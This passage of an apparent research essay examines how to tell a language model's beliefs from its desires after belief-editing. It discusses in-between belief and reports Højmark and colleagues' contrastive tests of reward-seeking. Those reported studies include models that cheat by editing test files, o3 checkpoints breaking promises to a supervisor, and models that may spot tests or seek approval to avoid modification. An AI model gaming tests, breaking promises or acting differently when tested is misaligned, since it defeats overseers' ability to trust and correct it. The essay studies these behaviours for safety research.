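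Someone who denies that models have beliefs would call "the belief was not updated" trivially true, because there was no belief to update. On this view, the sentence would be true even if uptake were 100% everywhere. Hofweber and colleagues consider a quick argument against this position: models know that Paris is the capital of France, knowledge is a kind of belief, and so models have beliefs. They find this argument too simple, because a model may have states that represent the world without having any that meet the requirements for belief.

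The denier can still use the uptake profile to describe the model's outputs, but loses a reason to criticise the model for differences within that profile. Hase and colleagues discuss the idea that a language model is like a database. If it is, its contradictions are the fault of the people who built it, and there is no reason to expect an edit to one entry to correct the rest. Hase and colleagues add that the comparison is less apt for models trained to give truthful and consistent answers.

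### In-between belief in people

People's answers and actions can conflict too, so an argument that the question is ill-posed in every mixed case would also rule out many ordinary reports about what people believe. Schwitzgebel's example of Ben is similar to the case of the citing assistant. Ben reads an email saying that the bridge he takes to work will be closed for a month, and realises that he'll have to go another way. The next day he drives towards the bridge and remembers the email only when he sees the bridge. He does the same thing the day after. He also forgets to allow extra time for the journey.

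Schwitzgebel (*In Between*, 2001) uses the term "in-between state of belief" for cases where it isn't quite accurate to say either that someone believes a proposition or that they fail to believe it. He treats believing as having a cluster of dispositions. Ben, for example, has some of the dispositions that go with believing that the bridge is closed, such as saying so when asked, but lacks others, such as turning off before he reaches it. Schwitzgebel argues that rival theories of belief should also allow for such cases, since a state may play only part of the role that a theory assigns to belief.

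A middling credence doesn't capture Ben's in-between belief that the bridge is closed, because he is certain when he reads the email and drives as if he had never seen it. Schwitzgebel says that a single number is often inadequate because dispositions can vary in many ways at once. Darrell Rowbottom suggests instead that Ben's credence shifts with the situation, much as b_c(p) does. Schwitzgebel objects that this leaves no way to describe a person's general attitude when the subject isn't on their mind. An uptake profile meets part of this objection for a model, because it describes how the model would respond across contexts even when the model isn't running.

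Some mismatches don't count against a belief. A skater who believes that the ice is thin may keep quiet because he would enjoy watching the others fall in. A man who trembles on a glass floor high above the street still believes that it will hold him, since few of his other dispositions suggest otherwise. Schwitzgebel's rough test is to reject an excuse if accepting it would make the generalisation useless. An assistant has an excuse for leaving out the deadline if its reply breaks off after three words. It has a poor excuse if it left out the deadline because nobody reminded it about the software, since ordinary users never will, and the belief matters most when it answers their questions.

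Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* includes conscious experiences, as well as thoughts and behaviour, among the dispositions relevant to belief. On that account, a model without experiences would lack part of what belief usually involves, even if it took up an edit uniformly. The behavioural criterion in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* is easier for a model to meet.

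Schwitzgebel also separates knowledge from belief. He thinks Ben knows all along that the bridge is closed, since knowledge is a capacity and belief is a tendency. Likewise, the assistant might know that users can't see citations, because it can say so when asked, and still be in between believing and not believing it. This describes both the 95% and the 30% without treating either as the true measurement.

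He has a practical reason for denying that sincere judgement settles what someone believes. His character Juliet is a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, but is more surprised when a Black student makes an insightful comment than when a white student does. If her considered judgement were enough for belief, she could be satisfied with her beliefs without changing how she treats her students. Similarly, researchers who relied on the quiz alone could be satisfied with an edit even if the model's other behaviour had not changed.

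### Shared memory and the pressure to reconcile

The comparison with people has a limit. When Ben reaches the bridge, he remembers the email and sees his mistake. One memory holds both the information that guides his driving and the information that guides his answers, and he has reasons to make them agree. Egan calls resolving such conflicts defragmentation, and suggests that a good way to do it is to compare the evidence for the two beliefs and give up the weaker one. People also press one another to do this. Schwitzgebel notes that others rightly rebuke us when our lives don't match what we say we believe.

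The citing assistant's conversations share weights, but the tax conversation contains no record of what the assistant told a researcher an hour earlier, so the assistant never encounters the contradiction. Egan asks how much fragmentation is possible within a single thinking subject, and imagines a body that one agent controls by day and another by night. A model with no memory between conversations is closer to that case than Ben is.

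But the difference is easy to exaggerate. Ben drives to the bridge again the next morning, and Juliet may know about her bias for years without losing it. No one should try to remove every inconsistency, either. Hase and colleagues point out that an agent that spent all its time making its beliefs coherent would get nothing else done.

Reasoning before answering gives a model some of what Ben has, because the written reasoning works as a shared memory within one conversation. If the assistant writes that readers can't see its links, and has also written that the deadline is on the linked page, both statements are in the same context, so it can correct the answer before sending it.

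But the claim has to come up first, and reasoning doesn't ensure that it will. Sutradhar and Roger left reasoning on for all their belief measurements, and uptake still varied by type of task. Højmark and colleagues' models also reasoned before acting, and the implanted facts still didn't come up in some environments. The Apollo Research post reports better recall when the training documents resembled the test. For a task that involved rewriting TypeScript code, for example, the documents could discuss what the rules require in TypeScript. Putting the test prompts in front of the documents worked best, although it made some models much worse at chatting. These methods teach a model to connect the fact with a particular task, but they don't show that it can notice and resolve a conflict between two tasks.

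A correction also doesn't last, because the assistant's weights don't change during a conversation. Ben may eventually learn the new route, but the assistant starts the next conversation with the same uptake profile. An assistant that kept notes could carry the correction forward. The note would be evidence in each new context, and the assistant might go back to the old claim if someone deleted the note.

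Researchers could test how much of the gap comes from a missing reminder by telling the assistant to write a sentence, before each answer, about what the reader will see on the screen. The instruction gives no evidence about whether the software displays citations. If uptake in ordinary answers rose from 30% to around 90%, the new information was available and the assistant had lacked a cue to use it. If the assistant wrote that the reader would see the links, it would still be relying on the old claim despite the cue. If it wrote that the links were hidden, then told the reader to click on one, it would be failing to apply the belief in its answer.

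## Separating belief from desire when an edit takes hold unevenly

An action depends on a belief and a desire together, so it rarely reveals either one. Suppose Rosa will pay up to $6 for a ticket that wins a case of wine if it rains tomorrow. She may think rain is 30% likely and value the wine at $20, or think it is 60% likely and value the wine at $10, since either combination makes the ticket worth $6 to her.

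Offering money instead of wine doesn't solve the problem. If Rosa runs an ice-cream stall, an extra dollar may matter more to her on a wet day. If she thinks rain is one-third likely and values a dollar twice as much when it rains, she will accept the same small bets on rain as someone who thinks it is 50% likely and values a dollar equally either way, so we can't distinguish the two people by any series of such bets.

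Smolin and Wilder avoided this problem by stating the payoffs in their prompts and using the model's stated probability as the scale for its belief. Researchers can't do the same for the citing assistant, because they want to find out how much it values citations.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the difficulty is general. It describes a person by a reward function, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner covers all of the person's reasoning, including biases and mistakes. Even an observer who knows exactly what the person does in every situation can't rule out any reward function, because each one can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces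 that behaviour.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because three odd explanations of the citing assistant's behaviour are about as simple as any explanation can be. The assistant might want nothing and act by fixed rules, it might want exactly what it does in each situation, or it might hate everything it does and always choose the action it likes least. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can easily compute the behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three explanations need only a few lines more than a description of the behaviour. These results depend on the programming language, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

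The theorem also applies to edits, even though an edit is an experiment and not just an observation. Researchers could list what the assistant does after every possible edit and treat the edited versions as further situations, and the same proof would apply to the longer list. To separate belief from desire, they have to assume that the edit changes a particular belief and leaves the desires alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, and show that observation alone can't supply them. When an edit takes hold unevenly, the assumption about belief is false for some of the answers that researchers want to explain.

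As Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, whom Smolin and Wilder quote, define the view, interpretationists infer a system's beliefs and desires together, by testing whether the hypothesis that it is rational and has both predicts its actions. After the edit, the assistant might have the new belief and a final desire for citations, or the old belief and no such desire. If both hypotheses predict its behaviour equally well, an interpretationist has no reason to prefer either, and may deny that there is a further fact about which is right.

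The assumption of rationality is also open to doubt. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that any system that predicts the next word must give incoherent probabilities and have intransitive preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. However, interpretationism requires only good enough predictions of behavior, and one open model's forecasts contained little incoherence that a bookmaker could exploit. Uneven uptake is a larger departure from rationality, since it can give one assistant opposite beliefs in a quiz and in its ordinary answers.

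Smith and colleagues describe belief, desire and action as a triad in which knowing two helps to predict the third. Observers of animals can usually guess the desire, because most behaviour serves feeding, fleeing, fighting or mating. If a dog creeps into the kitchen whenever its owner leaves, we can assume it wants food, so its behaviour is evidence that it believes there is food there. With language models, observers often know only the action. Editing a belief was meant to let researchers know the belief as well, but Smith and colleagues point out that researchers have to check an implanted belief in much the same way as any other.

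The action may also have a simpler cause. In another of their examples, a dog has learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably repeating a learned response rather than trying to make the owner believe it needs to go out. Under the citation test, similar persistence counts as a sign of a final desire, but a habit of citing could also produce it.

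### How 70% persistence can mislead

Suppose the assistant cited sources in every answer before the edit and does so in 70% of ordinary answers afterwards. Let *u* be the share of these answers in which the new claim guides it. Let *f* be the share of its citing that a final desire would sustain even if nobody could see the citations. (In the citing inequality, *f* was the value of citing as such.)

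The assistant still cites wherever the old claim guides it, which is in a share 1 − u of its answers. If *u* and *f* are independent, it also cites in a share *f* of the rest. Citing therefore persists at the rate

(1 − u) + u × f = 1 − u(1 − f).

Persistence of 70% means that u(1 − f) = 0.30, which fits many combinations:

| Uptake in ordinary answers (*u*) | Share of citing due to a final desire (*f*) |
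|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 |

Researchers who rely on a quiz that shows 95% uptake will conclude that a final desire accounts for about two thirds of the citing. If uptake in ordinary answers is actually 30%, as in the uptake profile described earlier, the desire accounts for none of it. Mistakes about uptake also matter more when uptake is low. Overestimating *u* by ten points raises the estimate of *f* by 25 points if the true value of *u* is 0.30, but by less than four if it is 0.85.

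The 70% does set limits on uptake and *f*. The assistant can have stopped citing only where the new claim guided it and no final desire took over, so an answer without the citation is more informative than one with it. Since the assistant stopped in 30% of answers, uptake must be at least 0.30 and *f* can't exceed 0.70.

Collecting more answers would make the 70% estimate more precise but would not narrow this range. A stronger edit could narrow it, as long as it didn't change the assistant's desires. If training on more varied documents cut citing to 40%, u(1 − f) would be 0.60. Uptake would have doubled, and *f* could be no higher than 0.40. If even stronger edits did not reduce citing further, either a final desire sustained the remaining citations or uptake had stopped rising.

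The assumption of independence may also be wrong. If *u* is 0.50, the formula gives an *f* of 0.40. But *f* could be as low as 0.20 if the final desire operates only where the new claim has taken hold, or as high as 0.70 if it operates in every answer where the old claim survives. Reinforcement learning might produce the second pattern. If graders rewarded sources most in tax answers, training could have strengthened both the desire to cite and the belief that users check in those answers.

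A deeper problem arises if citing is the only sign of what the assistant believes while it writes an answer, because researchers then have to measure both *u* and *f* from the same citations. They will take every surviving citation as a sign of the old belief if they assume the assistant has no final desire, or as a sign of a final desire if they assume the belief changed.

Other effects of the belief can help separate it from desire, such as whether the assistant writes out a filing deadline or sends the reader to a linked page. Smith and colleagues suggest studying beliefs that affect more than what a model asserts. They mention models trained to believe that the user is a particular gender and not to reveal this belief, which still affects their behaviour. Such evidence still depends on a desire, since the assistant will write out the deadline only if it wants the reader to have it, but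 researchers have better grounds for assuming that desire than a final desire for citations.

### Opposite edits

Højmark and colleagues developed a test that doesn't rely on persistence. It is designed to measure reward-seeking, which they define as how much a model's beliefs about its grader's preferences cause its behaviour. An edit must change only the intended belief and affect what the model does. It must also be contrastive, meaning that it assigns opposite preferences to the grader and another authority.

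They added the contrast after preliminary experiments that changed beliefs about one authority at a time. They had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. Each version should have responded most to documents about the authority it was trained to please, but the documents had roughly the same effect whichever authority they described.

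The models' written reasoning showed why. One set of documents described a fictional EU law that required list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The version that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership inferred that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. A model that cares only about users could reasonably infer that users like whatever graders reward, so belief transfer may not be specific to training on documents.

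Belief transfer could mislead researchers in the citation test too. After learning that users never see citations, the assistant might infer that the company no longer wants citations and, to please the company, stop citing. The researchers would wrongly conclude that it had been citing for its users.

To block such inferences, Højmark and colleagues train two copies of a model. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer explicit loops, while the second copy's documents swap these preferences. The grader and the users each get about 4,600 documents (about 10 million tokens), similar in tone, structure and variety. If the model serves its grader, the first copy should write more comprehensions than the second. If it serves its users, the second copy should write more.

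If R₁ and R₂ are the rates of comprehensions in the two copies, the log-odds gap is

logit(R₁) − logit(R₂).

A positive gap means that the model's behavior favors the grader. Log-odds account for how little room a rate has to move near 0% or 100%. A rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 95% to 98% are each about one unit.

### Testing models with known targets

Højmark and colleagues first applied the method to the three versions they had trained. On short Python tasks, every gap indicated the right authority. For example, when the grader and users swapped preferences, the grader-pleasing version's rate of using comprehensions changed by 81 percentage points.

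The user-pleasing version did less well. On three other sets of coding tasks, its average gap slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this mainly to how they trained it. The original model already favoured the grader, and the user-pleasing version named users as its priority in only 82% of direct questions, while the other two named their own targets in 99% and 94%. But in a separate test of actions, run before the edit, it sided with users about as often as the others sided with their targets, so some of the error may come from the method.

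A more independent check used models from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. These models had learned to cheat on coding tasks by changing the files that tested their code. On comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the cheating version. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

Højmark and colleagues then studied four checkpoints, or copies saved at different stages of training, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, while the gaps between other authorities changed much less.

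They also tested honesty. The model needed a certain file-editing tool to finish a coding task, but to get permission to work on the task, it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use that tool. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The late checkpoint broke its promise in 87% of cases when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and in 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. In log-odds, the gap between the two copies is about 4.2 at the late checkpoint and about 0.7 at the early one.

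Comparing one edited copy with the unedited model would have been misleading, because both edits made the early checkpoint break its promise far less often, even the edit in which the grader rewarded finishing the task. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about promises and honesty made the model more honest in general. Comparing the two edited copies with each other largely removes this effect, because it applies to both.

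### Equal and unequal uptake

Partial uptake is less of a problem for this test than for the citation test. Let *u* again be the share of cases in which the new claims guide the model, and assume that it is the same for both copies. Let r₀ be the rate of broken promises where the claims have no influence, and let r₁ and r₂ be the two copies' rates where they do. The gap is then

[u × r₁ + (1 − u) × r₀] − [u × r₂ + (1 − u) × r₀] = u(r₁ − r₂).

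If r₁ is 0.90 and r₂ is 0.10, the gap is 80 percentage points with full uptake and 24 with uptake of 0.30. Equal partial uptake shrinks the gap but can't reverse it. In the citation test, the same partial uptake would look like a final desire.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because a difference in uptake could in principle account for much of the increase from 16 points at the early checkpoint to 78 at the late one. When Højmark and colleagues asked directly, every checkpoint recalled the grader's preferences almost perfectly, but the models mentioned them far less often while working. The early checkpoint mentioned them in about 1% of its longest passages of reasoning on ten of the sets of coding tasks, and the late checkpoint in about 11%. These figures may understate uptake, since a model can act on a belief without writing it down, but they suggest that the late checkpoint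 made more use of what it had learned.

To allow for this, Højmark and colleagues repeated the coding-style analysis using only answers in which the model's reasoning correctly recalled an authority's preference. The gap in the grader's favour still appeared to grow, with a probability of at least 0.997 in each comparison. Any bias from this selection probably favoured the early checkpoint, because so few of its answers showed any interest in what authorities wanted. But the selection left very little data, since at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers qualified on each of the ten sets, and on several none did. The check also didn't cover broken promises.

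The absence of a gap is also ambiguous. In the promise task, Kimi K2.5 almost never wrapped its code in error handling, regardless of which authority preferred it, and its reasoning mentioned the relevant preferences in only about 1% of cases. It may not have been trying to please the grader, or it may not have recalled the claims about those preferences. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. They warn that, with a new model, the absence of a gap could mean either a lack of reward-seeking or a poor edit.

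Unequal uptake is more serious because it can reverse a gap. Suppose a model cares only about users. In 50% of its answers, it recalls only the grader's preference and assumes that users share it. In 10%, it recalls what users prefer, and in the other 40% it recalls neither preference. Its answers then favour the grader by 40 points, even though the model doesn't care about the grader's approval. A contrast blocks belief transfer only if the model recalls both preferences when it acts.

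The o3 checkpoints may often have considered only one authority's preferences. In the four sets of tasks where Højmark and colleagues counted mentions of each authority separately, the models' reasoning mentioned the grader's preferences far more often than anyone else's. A reward-seeking model would think about its grader more, but a model might also find claims about graders easier to recall while writing code, whatever it wanted. Højmark and colleagues propose testing this by contrasting the grader with an authority more closely tied to programming, such as Python's official style guide, but haven't done so.

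The researchers have better evidence that desire affects recall in the versions they trained themselves. One version aimed to please OpenAI's leadership, and its documents stated that EU law favored comprehensions while the leadership favored loops. It answered questions about the leadership's preference almost perfectly but got only 27% of the questions about EU law right. After training on the EU documents alone, it answered every EU question correctly, so the low score wasn't due to an inability to learn those documents.

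In a closer study of 312 answers about EU law, the model swapped the two authorities' preferences in 33%. In another 18%, it recalled both preferences correctly, then considered what the leadership would want and gave the leadership's preference anyway. Answering a quiz is an action, so a wrong answer can reflect either a desire or a missing belief. A model's desires may also influence which implanted claims it uses during a task, which is another reason to doubt that *u* and *f* are independent.

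The results also depend on how researchers deliver a belief. Højmark and colleagues also stated the authorities' preferences in the prompt. With this method, the gap in the grader's favour didn't grow between the early and late checkpoints, and it shrank in many comparisons. They suspect that the models recognised the stated conflict as a test. The late checkpoint was also generally less responsive to instructions in prompts. These are plausible reasons to trust the document results more, but Højmark and colleagues point out that those results also match the hypothesis they were testing and expected to hold, that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking.

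### Approval as a means or an end

A large gap shows that a model will change its behaviour to suit the grader, but not why it wants approval. It might want approval for its own sake. It might also want it because it believes low scores will lead its developers to modify it, or because it hopes to gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues count both kinds of motive as reward-seeking, and their method doesn't distinguish them. Their documents change the model's beliefs about what earns approval, but not its beliefs about what approval leads to.

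To separate belief from desire, researchers would need a second edit, such as one meant to make the model believe that graders' scores no longer affect any model. If the model still followed the grader, it might want approval for its own sake, or it might still believe that scores matter. This is the same ambiguity as in the citation test.

Researchers could still make the citation test more informative by teaching one copy of the assistant that the software displays links in the text but removes footnotes, and teaching another copy the reverse. An assistant that cites for its readers should put its citations where readers can see them. If the new claims guide the same share of answers, *u*, in both copies, then the copies' rates of footnote use can't differ by more than *u*. A difference of 60 percentage points would therefore mean that the new claims guided at least 60% of the answers.

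Suppose an edit that hides all citations has the same uptake, and citing persists in 70% of answers. If *u* and *f* are independent, *f* must be at least 0.50, which would be positive evidence of a final desire or a habit. The assumption of equal uptake is doubtful, however, because the assistant may easily recall where citations should go while it is placing one, yet fail to recall that nobody will see it.

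### Finding out what a model believes while it acts

Researchers could measure *u* more directly by branching the conversation. They could stop an answer about tax just before the first citation, copy the conversation, and ask in the copy whether the reader can see links. The original would continue without the question.

With 1,000 answers, the two explanations of 70% persistence should give different results. If *u* is 0.30 and *f* is 0, about 300 copies should report that links are hidden, and all 300 of their originals should stop citing. If *u* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.68, about 950 copies should report that links are hidden, and about 650 of their originals should keep citing.

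But the question itself might cause the model to use the new claim. An assistant with no final desire could then report hidden links in 950 copies, even though the old claim was guiding 700 of the originals. Citing would stop in 300 originals and continue in the other 650 whose copies reported hidden links, the same numbers that a final desire would produce. Researchers could check for this in the text written before the interruption. If an answer has just told the reader to check the link below, and its copy then reports that links are hidden, the question probably changed which claim the model was using.

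A yes-or-no question may also miss a small remaining credence, though a credence just above 0.1 can be enough to keep an assistant citing for its users. Researchers could offer Smolin and Wilder's bets in the copy. Suppose the model accepts a bet that wins 9 points if links are visible and loses 1 point otherwise, but refuses one that wins only 4. Its credence is then between 0.1 and 0.2, provided that it values points equally in both cases, an assumption that failed for Rosa.

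A probe that reads activations while the assistant writes would avoid the need to ask it a question. The probe can work only if similar activations occur whenever the model relies on the claim. Smith and colleagues explain why this might not happen. A chess program may often play a certain kind of attack because its search keeps finding good moves that fit it, without representing the attack internally. Similarly, the assistant might write as if its links were visible because most of the answers it learned from had visible links, without representing anything about what this reader can see.

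Friedman and Duede (2026) argue more broadly, in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, that methods that match internal representations or circuits to beliefs and desires are too fragile to answer the questions researchers care about. This objection is especially strong here because training a probe requires examples of what the model believed while it was acting. Researchers could create some by putting a notice about the software at the start of the context, but the probe might learn to detect the notice instead of the belief.

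Altering the activations would give stronger evidence than reading them. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic reduced the influence of Claude Fable 5's representation of its grader during training. The model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, so the representation was affecting what it did. If researchers shifted the citing assistant's activations towards "links are hidden" and it stopped citing, that would be evidence that the citing depended on its belief about the links. If it kept citing, it might have a final desire to cite, or the researchers might have altered a representation it doesn't use when deciding whether to cite.

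Models with known goals can help calibrate any of these tests. Researchers could train a control version of the assistant to cite only for its readers, then give it the same edit. Since the control's *f* is 0, its persistence rate equals 1 − *u*. If the control still cites in 70% of its answers, uptake is 0.30, and incomplete uptake alone can explain the original's 70%. If the control cites in only 5%, uptake is 0.95, which would put the original's *f* at about 0.68.

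This works only if the edit has the same effect on both models. An assistant trained to care about its readers may think more about what they can see, just as Højmark and colleagues' trained versions best recalled the preferences of the authorities they served. If uptake were 0.60 in the control and 0.30 in the original, researchers would calculate an *f* of 0.50 for an assistant that had no final desire.

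The edit may also change what a model wants. Before learning from the documents, Højmark and colleagues' three versions sided with their target authorities in 67% to 72% of test cases. Afterwards they did so in only 37% to 46%, although each still favoured its target about three times as often as either rival. If document training also weakened the control's concern for its readers, the control might stop writing out deadlines even where it believed its links were hidden. Researchers could check for this by giving both assistants documents of the same length on an unrelated subject and measuring any change in their citing and in how often they wrote out deadlines.
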